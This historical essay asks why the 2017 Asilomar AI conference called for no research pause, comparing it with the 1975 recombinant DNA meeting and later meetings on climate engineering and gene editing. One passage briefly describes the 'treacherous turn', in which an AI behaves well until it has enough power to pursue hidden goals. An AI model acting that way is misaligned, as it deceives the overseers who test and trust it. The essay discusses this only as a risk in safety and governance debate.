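Some of the people most worried about AI were at the 2017 conference. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave a talk. At the grant holders' workshop, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sat on a "red-team" panel about what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental tasks a person can. People like them were probably the most likely to ask AI researchers to stop, but nobody is on record as having done so.

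Still, participants did discuss slowing AI down on stage. Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, lists "How to slow it down" among the superintelligence panel's topics. The panellists mostly had in mind a later slowdown, once a machine close to superintelligence existed.

### Making the subject respectable

Scott Alexander explained on Slate Star Codex how the programme made it safe for sceptics to attend. The organisers scheduled one afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, so a professor could tell colleagues that he had come for the other sessions. Alexander thought this worked extremely well. Researchers who publicly doubted superintelligence heard calls for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety and the applause that followed, and then heard other people describe the lucrative grants they had won for such work.

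Asking the same audience to stop its research would have worked against this. Proposing a pause means telling colleagues that their current work is too dangerous to continue, while researchers can study how to make AI safe without criticising anyone. Bostrom had already written that a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field can expect "a howl of opposition from the research community." *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes this passage from his book.

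People who worried about AI also had reason to fear ridicule. In November 2014, Metz reports, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner so that Yann LeCun and others from Facebook could talk him out of his fears about AI. At another private conference in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris that the danger was "something you have made up." Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, then told the audience that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. LeCun, Harris and Etzioni had all been at the 2017 Asilomar conference. Given Etzioni's remarks a year later, a call for a pause in 2017 would probably have confirmed his low opinion of the subject.

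Safety researchers also needed help from the people they would have been asking to stop. Alexander describes an idea that was popular at the conference. An ordinary reinforcement learning program is designed to collect as much reward as it can. The alternative was a program designed to treat reward only as evidence of what people want, and to account for the possibility that it may have misread that evidence. Such a program would have a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person might understand human values better than it did.

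The technical people Alexander heard thought this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. Safety specialists could hardly have done that alone. Alexander took the need for rebuilding as support for Bostrom's view that people must study such ideas early so that the field can build them in.

The cautious approach seems to have had some success. In June 2018 Allan Dafoe, an Oxford researcher on AI governance who had also attended, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction."

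### The superintelligence panel

Max Tegmark moderated the panel. FLI posted the video, but the written versions are informal. The fullest is Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, which misspells one speaker's name and doesn't identify another speaker. It is more reliable for what people argued than for their exact words.

The accounts even differ about what one of the questions was. According to Guerreschi, all the panellists agreed that superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) also reports a consensus on "years," but adds that Tegmark then contrasted a hard takeoff, in which AI's abilities rise suddenly, with a soft one, in which they rise gradually. The website Big Think reports Musk's answer that an AI would one day match the most inventive human and then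 surpass everyone in a "matter of days." Musk was clearly talking about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Guerreschi probably confused with the time until that step began.

Whether anyone could slow down during the step from human-level AI to superintelligence depends partly on how long it takes. Over several years, developers would have time to notice what is happening and agree to wait, but if it takes days, as Musk said, they would have to agree beforehand.

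According to Guerreschi, Bostrom said that the current speed of AI progress was hard to change because such large forces were driving it. He thought people had more influence over the size of the leader's advantage. If whoever reached superintelligence first was far enough ahead, they could slow down for a few months during the transition without losing their lead.

Guerreschi also credits Bostrom with saying that a slow transition would be great but was hard to imagine, because being first would bring huge advantages. In this account, Bostrom said a slow transition might be possible if only one developer was able to succeed, since that developer could stop and think. He suggested that this might be a reason to have a society in which AI was restricted and unified.

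Demis Hassabis of DeepMind put more hope in an agreement on safety procedures among the most capable developers. They might decide, for example, that verifying their systems would take three years, and then take that time. He worried that developers in a race would cut corners, because safety work does not make an AI system more capable and may even hold it back. He expected coordination to be hardest between governments.

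One speaker argued that AI should have regulators. He said that he was not fond of them, but that governments already had them for aircraft, cars, drugs and food, and that AI was also a public risk. He expected that AI would be regulated too. Guerreschi does not name him, but the speaker mentioned dealing with car regulators all the time, which suggests he was Musk, the head of Tesla.

Musk, one of the conference's sponsors, went further that July, when he told US state governors that companies were competing too hard to hold back by themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'*, he wanted regulators to tell them "you all need to just pause and make sure this is safe." Within six months of the conference, he was publicly asking governments to impose a kind of pause, rather than asking his fellow attendees to agree to one.

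Musk told the panel that people needed a much faster connection between their brains and computers, and that AI should be available to anyone who wanted it, because a small group with such power could become dictators. Such wide access would have made Bostrom's plan harder, because if everyone has powerful AI, no developer has a long enough lead to slow down. The panelists could agree that going slowly would be safer and still disagree about whether power over AI should be concentrated or spread out.

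Harris made the best argument for acting early. People find it reassuring to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, he said, but this assumes "you know how long it will take to build this safely." If it takes 50 years to build superintelligence and 60 to learn how to make it safe, people who wait until the last decade to worry will start much too late. Harris did not use this argument to call for a pause. He also pointed out that more intelligence might help cure cancer and other diseases, which would make delay harmful.

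Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who worked at Google, favoured a slow transition too. But he doubted that technologists could solve the problem alone, because even a perfectly safe AI could do harm if the political system became totalitarian.

### Slowing down later

Bostrom and Hassabis disagreed about how much depended on an agreement, but both wanted the delay to come late, when developers had something dangerous to test. Alexander heard a similar argument from the political scientists and lawyers, who said that anyone close to superintelligence should have time to test it before releasing it. They argued that if two teams are equally close and the winner gains an enormous advantage, both will probably skip the tests. Alexander concluded on Slate Star Codex that countries need domestic regulation and international cooperation.

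If the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend nearly six months on tests and still finish first. A two-week lead would allow at most two weeks of tests. Hardly any lead would cover the three years in Hassabis's example, so his plan depends on rivals agreeing to wait. Bostrom's plan, with a delay of a few months, might require only that the leading laboratory be careful. Neither plan required anyone at the 2017 meeting to stop work.

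In her 2022 essay, Grace lists several good reasons to save the delay for later. Safety research may be more effective when researchers have advanced systems to study, and a developer in a race may be able to delay only for a limited time. If so, a year's delay in 2017 might help much less than a year's delay at the end of development. She thinks these arguments are plausible but could easily be wrong.

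The plan also has serious weaknesses. It works only if the leader recognises that the dangerous point is near and the tests reveal the danger. Alexander discusses the "treacherous turn," in which an AI system behaves well only until people have given it enough power to pursue its real goals. If its developers could not see how it made decisions, they might use up their whole lead on tests and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

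Bostrom's plan could encourage the race that Hassabis feared. A laboratory needs a lead before it can slow down, so one that thinks of itself as careful has a reason to move faster now, and its rivals may think of themselves in the same way. The plan also leaves slowing down, the hardest step, until developers are closest to success and most tempted to continue.

An early agreement to stop later could have dealt with some of this, but the 23 principles don't include one. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that people should "use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare." At a conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe called for urgent research on AI strategy and for work on global policy. Both proposed preparing for a decision that somebody would make later.

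Hassabis still hoped for agreed procedures nine years later. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports his plan for a body to test models before release. Geoffrey Irving, a former DeepMind safety researcher who became chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is less willing to wait. He told Tom Reed in an interview that the best time for governments to slow the race was in the past, but that the useful answer to when they should do it was now.

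### What Grace and Tegmark said later

Katja Grace, who spoke at the conference, published her essay almost six years later. It describes her part of the AI safety community over many years rather than the meeting in particular, and she warns that others may have had different experiences. She is still an unusually good witness because she knew many of the people involved.

Her definition of "slowing down" includes cutting the general pace of research, moving people from dangerous kinds of AI to safer ones, and halting a category of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. People around her had thought about avoiding work that sped AI up, and about coordinating at some future point, such as before companies deployed a system, but had given very little thought to slowing AI down at the time. The 2017 panel had followed much the same pattern.

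Grace reports three objections that Alexander had raised in a more recent post. A slowdown might mostly affect careful American companies and let reckless competitors get ahead. Coordinating the whole world seemed extremely difficult. Campaigning for slower progress would also be "defecting" against AI researchers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped keep safety on the labs' agenda.

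The objection about friendship shows a drawback of FLI's 2017 approach. Safety advocates had worked to get on good terms with the people building AI, and asking those people to stop could damage the relationships. Grace agrees with another writer that slowing AI had become a "quasi-taboo." FLI's conference had helped break the taboo on AI safety, but slowing down remained an awkward subject even among people who discussed safety every day.

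Grace argues that asking for caution doesn't betray anyone, since AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either and many agree that the risk is serious. She also argues that people wrongly treat AI as an arms race in which each side must build as fast as possible. To show why, she adapts a simple two-player game in which each player can build powerful AI or pass.

Building costs one unit. A player who builds while the other passes takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. If there is a 50% chance of destruction whenever anyone builds, the first player can expect these results:

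| First player's choice | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does better by matching the other. Passing yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival passes, and building yields −6 rather than −10 if the rival builds. Two players who trust each other can therefore both pass.

With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and pass whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. But Grace acknowledges that she made up the numbers, and that the harm from human extinction would be much more than ten times the cost of building AI. If destruction means a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to just under 1%. Someone who thought the risk was 5%, a typical figure among the researchers surveyed in 2016, would then want to stop if the rival would stop too.

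The game leaves out a lot, including how either player could check what the other was doing. But it weakens the argument that people at the 2017 meeting had to ignore the option of a pause because their rivals would race anyway. If they feared extinction, they could have benefited from finding out whether their rivals would stop, and several of those rivals were at the conference.

Grace suggests writing specific precautions for AI laboratories to take in well-defined future situations, "Asilomar Conference style," meaning the biologists' conference of 1975. These could include pausing a line of research entirely.

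In September 2023, six months after FLI's open letter calling for a pause, Tegmark said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid to say so in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers." He said his main goal with the letter was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk, who signed the letter, had not expected one either.

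In 2023, Tegmark therefore used a call for a pause to make a subject respectable, which the 2017 meeting had tried to do without one. By then, he told Albergotti, AI had progressed much faster than most experts predicted, and GPT-4 had arrived when they still thought such abilities were decades away. The audience had also changed, because the letter reached politicians and the public, who had no research of their own to protect. The same tactic might have failed with an audience of AI researchers in 2017.

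Tegmark's comments also show that FLI was willing to call for a pause without believing one would happen, so the small chance of success cannot fully explain why it didn't call for one in 2017. But he was describing people's mood shortly before the 2023 letter and defending a campaign he had led, so his comments are weak evidence that anyone at Asilomar secretly wanted a pause six years earlier.

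### Perhaps they did not want one

The simplest explanation for the silence is that most participants did not want to stop. Hassabis, LeCun and Sam Altman ran laboratories that were trying to build more capable AI, and Musk had helped found OpenAI for the same purpose. When Hassabis imagined developers taking three years to verify their systems, he assumed they would already have built systems advanced enough to need it.

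Not everyone who worried about catastrophes wanted AI to arrive later. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2015 that faster progress in AI could easily reduce the world's total risk of the worst disasters, because advanced AI might help prevent disasters from other causes. This only works if people manage AI's own risks. *Differential technological development*, an early essay on which technologies a funder might want to speed up, also considered which ones might create more risk if they advanced faster. Choosing what to fund is a milder way to influence the pace of research than asking anyone to stop.

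Grace also found more personal motives. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others loved technology and hated to sound opposed to it, or found the problem of building a mind too interesting to give up.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, had endorsed something close to the biologists' approach long before he joined the conference's policy panel. Patrick Lin told Conn that he often quoted an article in which Rees wrote that scientists "should forego experiments that are risky or unethical." Lin agreed with Rees, but he concluded that researchers should help steer their inventions from an early stage, and he did not name any AI experiment they should give up.

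Grace's account does not fit well with the idea that fear of ridicule was the main reason for the silence. If it had been, the most worried people would probably have supported a slowdown among themselves and kept quiet about it in front of AI researchers. But her friends, who already believed that AI might kill everyone, dismissed a slowdown even when they talked to her in private. Yudkowsky voiced his fears openly, but he thought that restraint by a few companies would not be enough. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and other leading laboratories held back, Facebook's would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

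Bostrom's comments on the panel suggest that he, too, would have liked a slow transition but did not think anyone could do much about the general pace. So the most worried participants probably wanted AI to go more slowly, but mostly kept to other plans because they did not think they could achieve a slowdown.

They may have reached that conclusion too quickly. Grace complains that people willing to spend more than a decade on the enormous technical problem of making superintelligence safe gave up on slowing it down almost at once. Social discomfort could be part of the reason, since it is easier to decide that an awkward request would fail than to make it. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people could probably bring one about, including some national leaders and perhaps people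 in China. But he said the heads of the laboratories did not want to hear this and were interested only in "the non-unilateral things."

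## Who could have made a pause hold

If ten laboratory leaders had agreed to a pause in 2017, each would have wanted to know that the other nine were keeping to it and that a laboratory that broke it would face consequences. The case that AI's self-governance was weaker than biology's is most convincing on this point. The biologists of 1975 had the authority of a national academy and the backing of a government agency that paid for much of their work, while FLI had neither.

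### Who stood behind each meeting

Berg's committee was formed through the National Academy of Sciences. After the 1973 vote in New Hampshire, the Academy's president referred the participants' letter to a new division, and Singer suggested Berg to lead a study. The Academy also endorsed the committee's 1974 letter. Fredrickson thinks this helped keep the letter from looking like the impulsive act of a few American scientists. After the 1975 conference, the organisers had to send their report to the Academy, which reviewed it before publication.

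The Academy gave the biologists standing, but it could not punish anyone. The NIH could, because it was a major source of the public money that basic research in biology depended on. It also funded some European laboratories. The agency was the conference's main funder, and at least ten participants worked for it, including a deputy director. So the people who would decide whether to turn the conference's conclusions into grant conditions had heard the arguments themselves.

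Only about half a dozen of the 1975 participants on Fredrickson's list worked in industry, at firms such as Merck, General Electric and Searle. One of them, Aaron Shatkin of the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, chaired the working group on animal viruses.

FLI organised the 2017 meeting on its own initiative, with money from private donors and an academic research centre. Three of the seven members of its scientific committee worked for Google, Microsoft or IBM, and enough company employees attended to block any principle. Conn's programme lists only one speaker as working for a US government agency, Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services. If the meeting had agreed on a pause, almost nobody there could have made it a condition of public funding.

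### What a breach cost a biologist

In 1997, while considering whether to recommend a ban on human cloning, a US bioethics commission asked the physician Robert Cook-Deegan whether earlier research bans had worked. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, he found no known breach of the biologists' voluntary deferral. He found two violations of the NIH guidelines that followed, and a widely publicised accusation that turned out to be mostly confusion over paperwork.

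The first violation occurred at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher who had been in the country for six months, did not know the difference between approval and certification, and used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones until March. Ullrich then destroyed them and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the first.

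The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* made the breach public in September. The Senate held hearings, and the university and the NIH investigated but took "no further action." A federal judge in a later patent case cast doubt on the findings of the two investigations.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School suffered more, although he had done nothing dangerous. He had served on the committee that wrote the NIH guidelines, though he considered the hazards imaginary. An environmental group requested NIH records under the Freedom of Information Act and found that a required agreement for his experiments was not on file. He could not use his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while investigators reviewed the case, after which they cleared him of breaking the safety rules.

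Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, received the harshest penalty. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. This broke the guidelines and, more seriously, the rules that protect human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he also had to show the report on his conduct to anyone reviewing his applications for NIH money or for this kind of research.

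The NIH could therefore damage a career, but its enforcement was uneven. The office in charge of recombinant DNA admitted it was "desperately understaffed," and outsiders exposed both the San Francisco and Harvard cases. The environmental group could discover that a document was missing from Thomas's paperwork only because a public agency was supposed to have it.

### The same breach in 2017

Suppose the 2017 meeting had agreed to stop work on programs that design better AI programs, and one laboratory had secretly carried on. If the laboratory belonged to Google or Facebook, probably only its own staff would have known. A campaign group could not have used the Freedom of Information Act to get the company's files, because the act covers only federal agencies. If an employee had told a journalist, FLI could have criticised the company in public, but the company would still have had its money,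 its computers and its program.

FLI would have had a little more leverage over a university laboratory, because it could have cancelled any grant it had given the laboratory. A federal agency could have done much more, but no agency would have been a party to the agreement, so officials would have had no rule to enforce.

Embarrassment might have had some effect. It probably did much to sustain the biologists' deferral before there were any rules, and AI companies that wanted to hire the best researchers had reason to care what those researchers thought of them. But most molecular biologists could expect to lose only some time and perhaps priority for a discovery by waiting, while an AI company might also have feared losing a market to a rival that cheated.

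### Grants, employers and conferences

FLI's grants gave it little power to enforce a pause. Even if all of Musk's $10 million had gone to the 37 research teams, the average grant would have been about $270,000, which a large company could easily replace. According to Conn's programme, the grant holders who spoke at the workshop worked on subjects such as teaching AI systems human values, verifying software, governance and education, so withdrawing their money would mainly have stopped research on making AI safe.

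Public funders had more money, but Cook-Deegan describes a case in which withholding it backfired. From 1980 the US government effectively refused to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation, because officials had let the board meant to review it lapse. The research continued in private clinics. In 1988 a congressional research office concluded that the government had given up its "most direct line of authority" over the field. A ban on federal funding for some kind of AI research in 2017 would probably have had a similar effect, since the companies could already pay for it themselves.

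The heads of the companies had the most direct control. Demis Hassabis could have told DeepMind's staff to stop a project, and Larry Page helped lead the company that owned DeepMind. An employer's order is in some ways stronger than a grant condition, because the employer also controls the computers and can see who is using them. But the company enforcing the pause would also have profited from breaking it. The NIH had no such conflict, since it would not have made money if a laboratory had reached the insulin gene first.

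Blue and Hogan cite a review of 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines for businesses, which found that competition and secrecy undermined principles such as transparency and accountability. Their own example is Google's later firing of two AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. If employees can lose their jobs for criticising their company's research, outsiders cannot count on them to report a breach.

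Journals and conferences controlled credit for being first with a discovery, which Fredrickson calls the "paramount personal reward" of science. AI researchers often got this credit through conference papers. Francesca Rossi, president of one of the field's main international conferences, helped to organise the 2017 meeting. Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the main American association for AI, spoke there. They could have asked their organisations to reject papers based on paused research.

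This might have worked on university researchers, but a company that expects to sell a product can do without a publication. It also would not have stopped anyone from running a dangerous program, because reviewers see a paper only after the work is done. And it depends on authors telling the truth. *Science* published the San Francisco insulin paper in June 1977, three months before its own reporter revealed the breach. Yi adds that people later suspected the scientists had not done the experiment as they described it, since they finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid they said they had used.

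The biologists might also have been able to enforce rules through the patent on their basic technique. In June 1976, when colleagues at a meeting challenged Stanley Cohen about the patent, he replied that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a licence. Stanford's licensing manager had admitted earlier that the main safeguard was responsible behaviour by scientists. AI researchers in 2017 did not have even this option, because there was no single patent that every laboratory needed.

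Attendees at the 2017 meeting might have slowed some university research by combining these levers. They could not have held back a determined company, and companies had the most money and computing power.

### Did the process favour industry?

Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting had a worse problem than a lack of power. They argue that FLI used it to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a high priority, and that this drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. They also argue that FLI left the public out of the process and helped the industry keep control of AI governance. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, they write, whereas the people and institutions behind the 2017 meeting all had "vested financial interests in AI development."

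Blue and Hogan support this contrast by quoting a warning from Paul Berg. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg recalled with some pride that scientists had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA before politicians or journalists did. He advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late."

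Several of Blue and Hogan's claims about the meeting are weak. They name Meredith Whittaker among the leading critics of the AI industry who were conspicuously absent, but she is on FLI's attendee list and in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose book they cite on AI's environmental damage, spoke on the panel about law. They also complain that human rights organisations were missing and give Gebru's research institute as an example, but it did not exist until 2021. The head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a director at Human Rights Watch both spoke on the policy panel.

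Blue and Hogan are right about the other five critics they name, including Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, none of whom is on FLI's list. But the programme does not support their claim that much of the conference was about ways to get around regulation. The law session was about how to update legal systems and treaties so that they would "keep pace with AI," and one speaker on the superintelligence panel argued that AI needed regulators. Also, not everyone behind the meeting had a financial interest in AI. Bart Selman and Stuart Russell, for example, were university professors.

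Their complaint that the public was left out is much stronger. FLI chose the guests, who chose the principles, and everyone else could only sign the result or ignore it. Inviting a few critics such as Whittaker did not change this, because under the 90% rule she had little more power than any other guest to get a principle adopted.

Writing about FLI's 2023 letter, Blue and Hogan put the chances of a real moratorium at "slim to none" because stopping was so at odds with the industry's need for profit. This is also a reason to doubt that a pause could have lasted in 2017. It already applied to the companies at the meeting, though less strongly because AI products earned much less then.

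Berg's warning fits the timing of the two meetings, though the biologists had less time than he implies. The US patent office approved most of Stanford's claims to the technique a month after the 1975 conference. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. If Berg's committee had written its letter three years later, it would have been asking some of its own colleagues to give up a business.

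Restraint in biology did not end as soon as companies arrived. Cook-Deegan agrees with Grace that privately funded laboratories followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech went to some trouble to comply. The guidelines required scarce high-security laboratories for work with natural human DNA, so Boyer had chemists build an artificial insulin gene instead. Companies can evidently work within rules that do not legally bind them. But those rules came from a public agency, and companies knew that Congress might pass stricter ones.

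### The biologists did not govern themselves alone

Critics have made some of the same complaints about the 1975 Asilomar conference. Blue and Hogan take their title from Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science who argued in 2015 that the Asilomar approach "gets democracy wrong." As they describe his argument, people should decide together what they want from a technology, instead of leaving the decision to those who stand to profit from it. Hurlbut is concerned with who frames the question as well as who is invited, because when scientists decide which risks count, the public and the government can only react to the scientists' framing.

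The 1975 organisers deliberately kept their question narrow. According to Yi, they considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written about who should decide how people use genetic engineering. Signer offered to talk about eugenics and control over the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him.

Their motives were mixed too. When one working group presented its cautious report, Joshua Lederberg said he feared its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation." Cohen later campaigned against laws on recombinant DNA research. Grace counts avoiding regulation among the meeting's effects, since the scientists ended up with flexible rules they had largely designed themselves.

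Biologists could also be careless about promises to each other. In the early 1970s, Andrew Lewis of the NIH was studying hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous. He persuaded the agency to share them only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson reports that a number of them signed the agreement and then broke it. Lewis's experience makes it hard to believe that molecular biologists were better than AI researchers at policing themselves.

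An observer who spent three months in Boyer's San Francisco laboratory during the insulin race wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Some biologists competing for a valuable discovery behaved much as one might fear AI companies would.

The federal government made the biologists' restraint last. The NIH kept its rules strict until the end of 1978. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. None became law, but a biologist who ignored the NIH rules risked prompting Congress to pass one. Cook-Deegan thinks this risk partly explains why biologists obeyed. In his account, they first feared the hazard and later feared that a breach would turn the public against their research. But he suspects they would have broken the rules more often if the NIH had made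 them more burdensome or less flexible.

In January 2017, White House officials thought human-level AI was decades away, so a company that refused to join a voluntary pause had no reason to think the government would impose something worse.

### Researchers or public authority?

Only the seven months between the 1974 letter and the 1975 conference come close to testing what the biologists could do by themselves. The deferral held in the United States without enforcement, which is some evidence that the biologists were better at governing themselves than AI researchers. But many of the biologists knew that the NIH would soon set rules and would still review their grants. AI researchers never tried a pause, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to one for seven months.

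If a single public agency had funded most advanced AI research in 2017, it could have made a pause a condition of its grants, and Hassabis and LeCun would have had to take it seriously. Judging by the insulin race, Berg's colleagues would have found their deferral much harder to keep if they had worked for rival drug companies in 1974. The seemingly weaker self-governance in AI therefore comes mostly from who paid for the research and the lack of a public body with power over it.

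The lack of a public body does not explain why the researchers included no request to any agency in the 23 principles. The principles call for a "constructive and healthy exchange" with policy-makers, whereas Berg's committee asked the NIH for guidelines in the same letter that announced the deferral. No agency in 2017 had as much power over Google as the NIH had over a university biologist, so a request might have achieved little for years. But the NIH had no committee on recombinant DNA until Berg and his colleagues asked for one.

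## What other cases show about the two explanations

Other cases can help separate the two explanations because they differ from the 2017 meeting in how mature the technology was, who had power over the researchers, or both. If immaturity was the whole cause, AI developers should have started holding back as their systems improved, and scientists in other fields should not have restricted work on technologies that were still distant. If weak self-governance was the whole cause, better AI systems should have made little difference to whether developers held back, and scientists who depend on public money should have found restraint easier.

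These cases are not independent. Berg had a role in two of the later meetings, and the two leaders of a 2009 AI meeting advised FLI in 2017.

### AI researchers at Asilomar in 2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked leading researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they picked the site mainly because it was a "fabulous place for a reflective meeting," but also because of what happened there in 1975. When FLI chose Asilomar eight years later, at least two of its advisers had already used the parallel deliberately.

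Horvitz and Selman wanted their report to be as clear as the biologists', but wrote that "the symbolism stops there." The biologists had met during a moratorium, after a rapid series of discoveries. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress," and its researchers were a little disappointed by the slow pace.

The panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was. It still recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. It also wanted researchers to prepare for malicious software that could learn about its victims, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks. The panel therefore deferred nothing, and was willing to act before any harm had occurred, as long as the action was more research.

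In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action." Five years later, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mostly because machines were finally starting to perceive the world well.

The 2009 meeting supports the immaturity explanation. Horvitz and Selman cited slow progress as a reason their situation differed from the biologists', and did not mention rival companies or the difficulty of enforcing a pause. But people who see no danger don't need to enforce a pause, so the meeting doesn't show whether AI researchers would have kept to one if they had wanted it. The panel's members also led the field and had a "deep enthusiasm" for its future, and they may have been too quick to dismiss outsiders' fears.

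### Climate engineering in 2010

Climate engineering means deliberately changing part of the climate system to counter the effects of greenhouse gases, for example by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. In March 2010, more than 175 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar to discuss how to govern research on it. Margaret Leinen, who headed the nonprofit that sponsored the meeting, wrote in *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (2011) that it "consciously drew on the example" of the 1975 meeting. Paul Berg was its honorary chair.

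The scientific organising committee issued a statement on the participants' behalf. It said that people did not yet know enough about the risks to decide whether to use these techniques, and concluded that "further research is essential." Berg's committee had admitted similar ignorance in 1974, but it asked biologists to stop.

The organisers later proposed five principles: research should aim at the collective benefit of humankind and the environment, governments should clarify who is responsible for large experiments, scientists should work openly, assessment should be independent, and the public should be involved. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) describes the final report as urging caution and humility, but the final report did not recommend deferring any experiment. Under the principle on open research, a risk assessment should include the harm from "reduced understanding if the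 experiment is not conducted."

The participants produced only principles, much as happened in AI seven years later, but climate engineering differed from AI in ways that make the comparison useful. Some of its experiments, such as releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, would have been fairly easy to define. Leinen also expected research funders and governments, which had real power, to consider adopting the principles.

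The purpose of the climate engineering meeting may explain the lack of a pause better than either immaturity or weak self-governance. Scientists had begun calling for research on climate engineering, and the sponsor wanted a framework that would let the research go ahead. FLI had a similar reason not to ask for a pause in 2017.

The comparison has limits. The climate researchers were mostly proposing experiments, so they had less to pause than the biologists of 1974. They also worried that the world was failing to cut its emissions, so delay carried a risk for them that the biologists had not faced.

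### Gene editing in 2015

Gene editing lets scientists change DNA at chosen points inside living cells. If they edit a human embryo, sperm or egg, the resulting child will carry the change and can pass it on. The American, British and Chinese academies of science and the US National Academy of Medicine held a summit on the technique in Washington in December 2015. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee, and Berg was a member.

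The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research, including on human embryos, provided nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use of heritable editing "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. It also recommended revisiting the question regularly.

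BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) points out that the summit stopped short of recommending a ban and put off setting standards. But the committee named an act that doctors and scientists should not carry out, and said what would have to change before they could. This was effectively a deferral, and none of FLI's 23 principles goes as far.

The summit seems to favour the immaturity explanation, because the technique already existed and the committee could say exactly which use it feared. But existing law also supported the scientists. The committee noted that many countries already restricted or banned heritable editing, and that there were few compelling uses, so a delay would do little harm to patients and companies. We would therefore expect restraint under either explanation. The committee's twelve members also issued the conclusions in their own names, without needing 90%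 of the participants to agree.

The scientists' statement did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The government could punish him, though, and a court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### The Asilomar anniversary in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people went to Asilomar for *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*, a summit marking 50 years since the biologists' meeting. The guests included artists, activists and Indigenous people as well as scientists, and the five themes ranged from AI to the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, took part in the debates on biological weapons and describes the summit in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

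Cobb writes that the participants could never have had a single debate like the one in 1975, because they had so many interests and no overriding problem. They soon found that they could not even agree on a position paper for each theme. Small groups instead wrote separate statements, which they called "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each one needed the support of at least 10% of attendees. The organisers published 27 entreaties.

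Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) criticises the entreaty as a format, using speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by saying things. On this account, the biologists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty asks other people to act, so its signatories make no commitment that a regulator could turn into rules.

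The distinction is useful, but it exaggerates the difference between the two meetings. Berg's committee also made requests in 1974, including the one that led the NIH to set up its advisory committee. A government can turn a request into a rule if the request is specific enough.

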